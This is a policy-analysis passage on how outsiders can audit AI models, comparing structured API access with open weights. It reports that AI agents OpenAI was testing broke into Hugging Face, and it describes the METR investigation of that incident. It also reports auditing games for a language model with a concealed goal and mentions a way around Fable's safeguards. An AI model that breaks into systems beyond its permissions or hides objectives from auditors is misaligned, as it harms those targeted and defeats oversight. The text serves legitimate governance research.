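*Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a test in which GPT models audited small networks that predicted outcomes for simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The auditors had a calculation tool that exposed either a network's weights or only its predictions, and they did equally well with both. However, the largest network had only 38,401 weights, and an auditor can map the behaviour of such a small network far more thoroughly by querying it than it could map that of a modern language model.

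*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports the other result. Teams in an auditing game looked for a goal concealed in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found it and a team limited to an API did not. This is good evidence that an ordinary API can hide something important, but weaker evidence that outsiders need the weights, because the successful team also had the training data. Shevlane had suggested letting researchers search a model's training data without downloading it, and the game does not show whether that would have been enough.

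### Could a better interface support reliable science?

Scientists use closed models to study language models in general as well as to audit particular ones. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider closed models "generally unsuitable" for evaluating, comparing or explaining language models. They define a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text through a hidden process. A better interface could address some of their objections more easily than others.

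Unstable versions are the easiest problem to fix in principle. Companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it. In one test of identifying prime numbers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat that comparison because the GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. A developer could let researchers choose an exact version and promise to keep it running for some years, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did this and gave proper assurances. Even a promise is less secure than the researcher's own copy, since the company may change its mind or close.

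A developer could also supply much of the missing information. A product that looks like a language model may also contain hidden instructions, filters and a web search, so a researcher can't tell which part produced a result. OpenAI avoided this with the original GPT-3 by serving the model without such additions, and a research interface could do the same. Researchers also want to know the probability a model assigns to particular words, which is a better guide to its confidence than asking it how sure it is. GPT-3 once provided this, as did Jurassic-1, another closed model, in 2021. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since those two that let users look up any word they chose. In this respect, research access became more limited after Shevlane called for deeper access, perhaps partly because developers feared their models would be copied.

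Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models can't support research into a model's internal mechanisms, because they define a closed model as one that returns only text. Their objection wouldn't apply to an interface that returned activations. They also say that open weights are only sometimes enough for this research, because some questions require training data or checkpoints. A developer could offer those through an interface too.

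Researchers who use an interface have to trust its owner, and this is hard to avoid. A researcher who sends code to a developer has to believe that the developer ran it on the right model and returned the real results. That risk is reasonable when studying how a model does arithmetic, but serious when checking the developer's own claims, as in the manipulation test by Goyal and colleagues. Deeper access helped in that test, but a determined developer could try to fake the activations too.

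Even a poor interface is enough for some purposes. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that a behaviour, including a harmful one, is possible. A researcher who gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has shown that the model could produce them, even if the company changes it the next day.

### Remote access to a model's internals

The arrangement Shevlane described, in which researchers submit code, now exists. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that combines NNsight, a programming tool, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that runs large models for researchers to share. The paper cites Shevlane's work among the surveys of researchers' needs that informed the system.

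A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight much as if the model were on their own computer. NNsight records the steps and sends them to NDIF, which inserts them into the model's calculations at the right points. The researcher gets back only the values they asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code increase the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model, which then continues the phrase "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also collect gradients and change weights through the system, so it offers most of what Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors.

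But NDIF does this for open-weight models. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as hosting the largest "open pretrained" models, which anyone with enough hardware could run themselves. NDIF spares researchers the cost of that hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open models were available. One model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to run. Publishing weights therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders can study them, and a good interface may be more useful to a university laboratory that can't run the model itself.

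NDIF also shows that remote research on a model's internals is practical, though not that it is safe for a company with weights to protect. Its designers had no secret weights to guard, and they wanted it to support every experiment researchers could run on their own hardware. A company building a proprietary version would have to decide which internal values to withhold, which is the problem Shevlane left open.

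The companies with the most capable closed models have not offered such a service to researchers in general. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose internal states outsiders could see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe outside access to internals, training data and internal test results as "highly limited". They add that even black-box access depends on the developer's discretion.

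## Who decides on access, and whether that concentrates power

Under structured access, the company that makes a model also chooses who may examine it. A researcher who finds a serious fault may drive away customers, and the company can reject the researcher's application, allow a week for work that needs two months, or end access after an unwelcome result. Even if the company means well, researchers who will want access again have a reason to temper their criticism. With open weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without permission for as long as they like, use methods the developer would never have approved, and publish what they find.

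Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* what outside evaluators face when they depend on a company's API. The company may give them free credits, sometimes worth $1,000 or more, but it may also monitor their use and can cut them off. Evaluators often can't confirm which version of the model they are testing, or whether customers use the same one. OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Tan and colleagues warn that restrictions like this can hinder independent evaluation.

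Tan and colleagues don't think open weights are enough, because without the training data and the details of later training, outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims or fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Researchers who have only the weights can still examine activations and gradients, so Tan and colleagues go too far when they write that such researchers can only observe outputs. But they are right that the weights contain no record of how the developer made the model.

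Even with open weights, users still depend on the company's later decisions. Meta can stop publishing models at any time, and Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for its Llama models is revocable. Revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy, though a cautious university might have to stop using it. Open weights therefore guarantee outsiders some inspection of a model, but not a complete one. An interface could offer a fuller inspection, including training data and internal records, but only if someone makes the company provide it.

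### Shevlane's replies

Shevlane answers a slightly different criticism, that developers will decide which capabilities other people may use, perhaps with their own sales in mind, and won't have to account for those decisions. He denies that giving everyone the weights would spread this power.

Shevlane borrows a distinction from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who separated the different meanings of a "right". A person with a freedom may do something, while a person with a power can change what others may do. When a developer publishes a model, it gives up its power to set rules for how the model is used. Each user gains the freedom to use the model as they like, but nobody gains the power to set rules for others.

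Shevlane thinks "democratization" is ambiguous. It can mean that many people are able to use a technology, or that people can decide together how developers design and deploy it, as citizens do in politics. Publishing a model lets more people use it but can undermine their collective control over it. If most users of a language model agreed that nobody should generate fake news with it, they could not enforce this on a user who had a copy and disagreed.

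Shevlane also doubts that wide availability helps the weak. In what he calls a crude analogy, making handcuffs widely available doesn't spread the power to arrest people, because the law permits police officers to use them for that. He expects many AI technologies to favour people who already have legal authority, data or money. An employee, for example, can't just start using an AI surveillance system on the boss. A developer that controls access, however, could refuse to serve a government that wants AI for political repression.

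These are good replies to the view that publishing a model distributes control over it, but they don't address the claim that freedom to inspect a model is itself a check on its developer. A researcher who suspects that a model gives worse medical advice to women needs to be able to run the test and publish the result, neither of which requires power over other users. With open weights, the developer can't prevent her from doing either.

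The handcuffs analogy doesn't work for inspection, because inspection is useful even to people who have no authority. If an employer's surveillance system ran on an open-weight model, a trade union could hire someone to test that model for bias without asking the employer or the vendor. The union would still have to find out which model the system used and how the employer had set it up.

Critics can even draw some support from Hohfeld's scheme. A researcher who uses a company's API has a permission that the company can withdraw, so the company holds a power over the researcher. The researcher lacks a claim, Hohfeld's term for a right that puts somebody else under a duty, but a law could create one.

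### Taking the decision away from the developer

Shevlane writes that the only way to distribute the power structured access gives developers is to place it within a wider system of governance. He sketches a few ways to do this and does not insist that developers decide alone.

One option Shevlane describes is a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. A central hub would host models from many developers. The body running it would employ experts to decide, under common standards, who could use which capabilities, and it would monitor whether users followed the rules. The idea appeals partly because many academic laboratories can't afford to build and police their own interface.

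A hub would separate decisions about access from selling it. But the developers with the most reason to join are small ones, whose models are probably the least dangerous. A leading company already has an interface and would have to trust the hub with weights it is trying to keep secret. A hub with the weights of several leading models would also attract thieves, and it would concentrate decisions about access even further, with the hub making them instead of the companies. Shevlane mentions elsewhere that developers could outsource the decisions. An independent body could then rule on applications while each company kept hosting its own model, but the company would still control what an approved researcher received in practice.

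Governments could also set standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom. Shevlane compares this to laws that bar shops from selling alcohol to children. Governments could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests. Independent civil society bodies could set such standards instead.

Requiring companies to give researchers access would best answer the critics, because a company couldn't then refuse someone whose findings it feared. Shevlane gives this remedy a single sentence and doesn't say who would qualify as a researcher, settle disputes or pay.

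Tan and colleagues also turn to public institutions, although they start from open models. They want governments, national laboratories, universities and nonprofits to host and maintain models using public money. Such a host would have no product to protect. However, it could guarantee inspection only of models whose weights it had, which would exclude the proprietary models that raise the problem.

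### The terms on offer in 2026

Companies still set most of the terms. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the published rules of ten programmes that give academic or nonprofit researchers access to leading AI models or to computing for AI. AI companies ran six of them. Nine of the ten stated who was eligible, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it or what came of it. For example, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered credits for a year, while Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave no duration, and neither reported a measure of use.

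Three of the six company programmes gave no duration for access, and neither did three of the four run by universities, a consortium and a public agency. These omissions look more like ordinary administrative vagueness than a plan to keep researchers dependent, but they still make it hard to plan a long study.

The company's approval may also not be enough. Lavinda had obtained a 25-place workspace for her research group, but her university required staff to check with its technology office before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked for a decision and received an automated ticket. Eighteen days later, she had no substantive answer.

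Lavinda relied on two separate rounds of AI-assisted coding. Their results often differed on matters of interpretation, such as who was liable for misuse, but matched on the counts for eligibility, duration and use. A bigger limitation for this question is that these programmes mostly supply AI as a tool for science. A chemist who uses free credits to analyse data isn't auditing the model, so the counts are weak evidence on whether companies shut out researchers who might embarrass them.

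Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities have a firmer basis for requesting access, because the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues try to make these terms more specific by proposing three levels of access, each including the one before it.

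| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Queries, the model's reasoning, versions without safety training, option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Activations, gradients, full access to the safety filters |
| Information | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
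| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The 20 business days come from the Code, which describes this as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide level 2 access today without serious security risks.

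The scheme is somewhat circular, because Charnock and colleagues based the first two levels partly on what companies already did. Level 2 includes no more information about training data than level 1, since no leading company appeared to have disclosed more. If every company holds back, a standard based on current practice stays low. Companies would also choose which level suited their own model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code's wording requires, so a reluctant company could dispute its obligations.

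### An investigation by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting. California's law SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI still allowed an external investigation, which Goyal and colleagues describe as the only one.

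METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these terms:

- Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two.
- The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, and so were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.
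- The researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

METR got better access than these terms suggest. OpenAI first provided about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning. When METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set, so METR ended up with about 1,300 records. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

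METR was still there by invitation, and it writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The researchers knew that their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but it is unusually candid about the pressure that critics of company-controlled access expect.

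The team also depended on OpenAI's technology. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model for much of the analysis. That model had powered some of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

Having the weights would have solved only part of this problem. The researchers could have questioned the main model and examined it with their own choice of tools. But their evidence came mainly from agents' records and messages, which nobody could recover from the weights. Publishing the weights of a model that had just taken part in a break-in might also have made the public less safe.

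The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. This could take weeks or months. An investigator would need access to the company's records and staff throughout, and the company could end the visit at any time unless it had a legal duty to cooperate.

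### When a government controls the interface

Shevlane hoped that governments would make decisions about access more legitimate and consistent. The US government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model shows that state control can have a different result. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic, the department ordered it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, which would have included any outside researchers who were studying them.

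David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed about the danger, saying that the method was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

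The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks export law plausibly supported it, but he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export". When a foreign customer sends a question to an American server, the weights stay on the server. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

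The US government reversed its restriction within three weeks. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) describes the government's approach as volatile. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards and that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

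A supporter of structured access could count this as a success for recall, since no government could have withdrawn a published model in an afternoon. But the ability to recall a hosted model also weakens Shevlane's hope that hosting could keep AI from repressive governments. A company can refuse to serve a foreign government, but it has much less room to refuse the one whose laws it must obey, and whoever can give the company orders controls access for all its users at once.

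The United States has since moved towards a more regular system, though not an open one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that an executive order in June provided for the government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

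*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written while the framework was still unpublished, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, American rules could block foreign government evaluators even when a company is willing to give them access.

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein saw no such standards in the Commerce Department's letter. The facts were still unclear when he wrote, three days after the order. An outside evaluator with a legal right to test Fable 5 might have established how serious the disputed flaw was.
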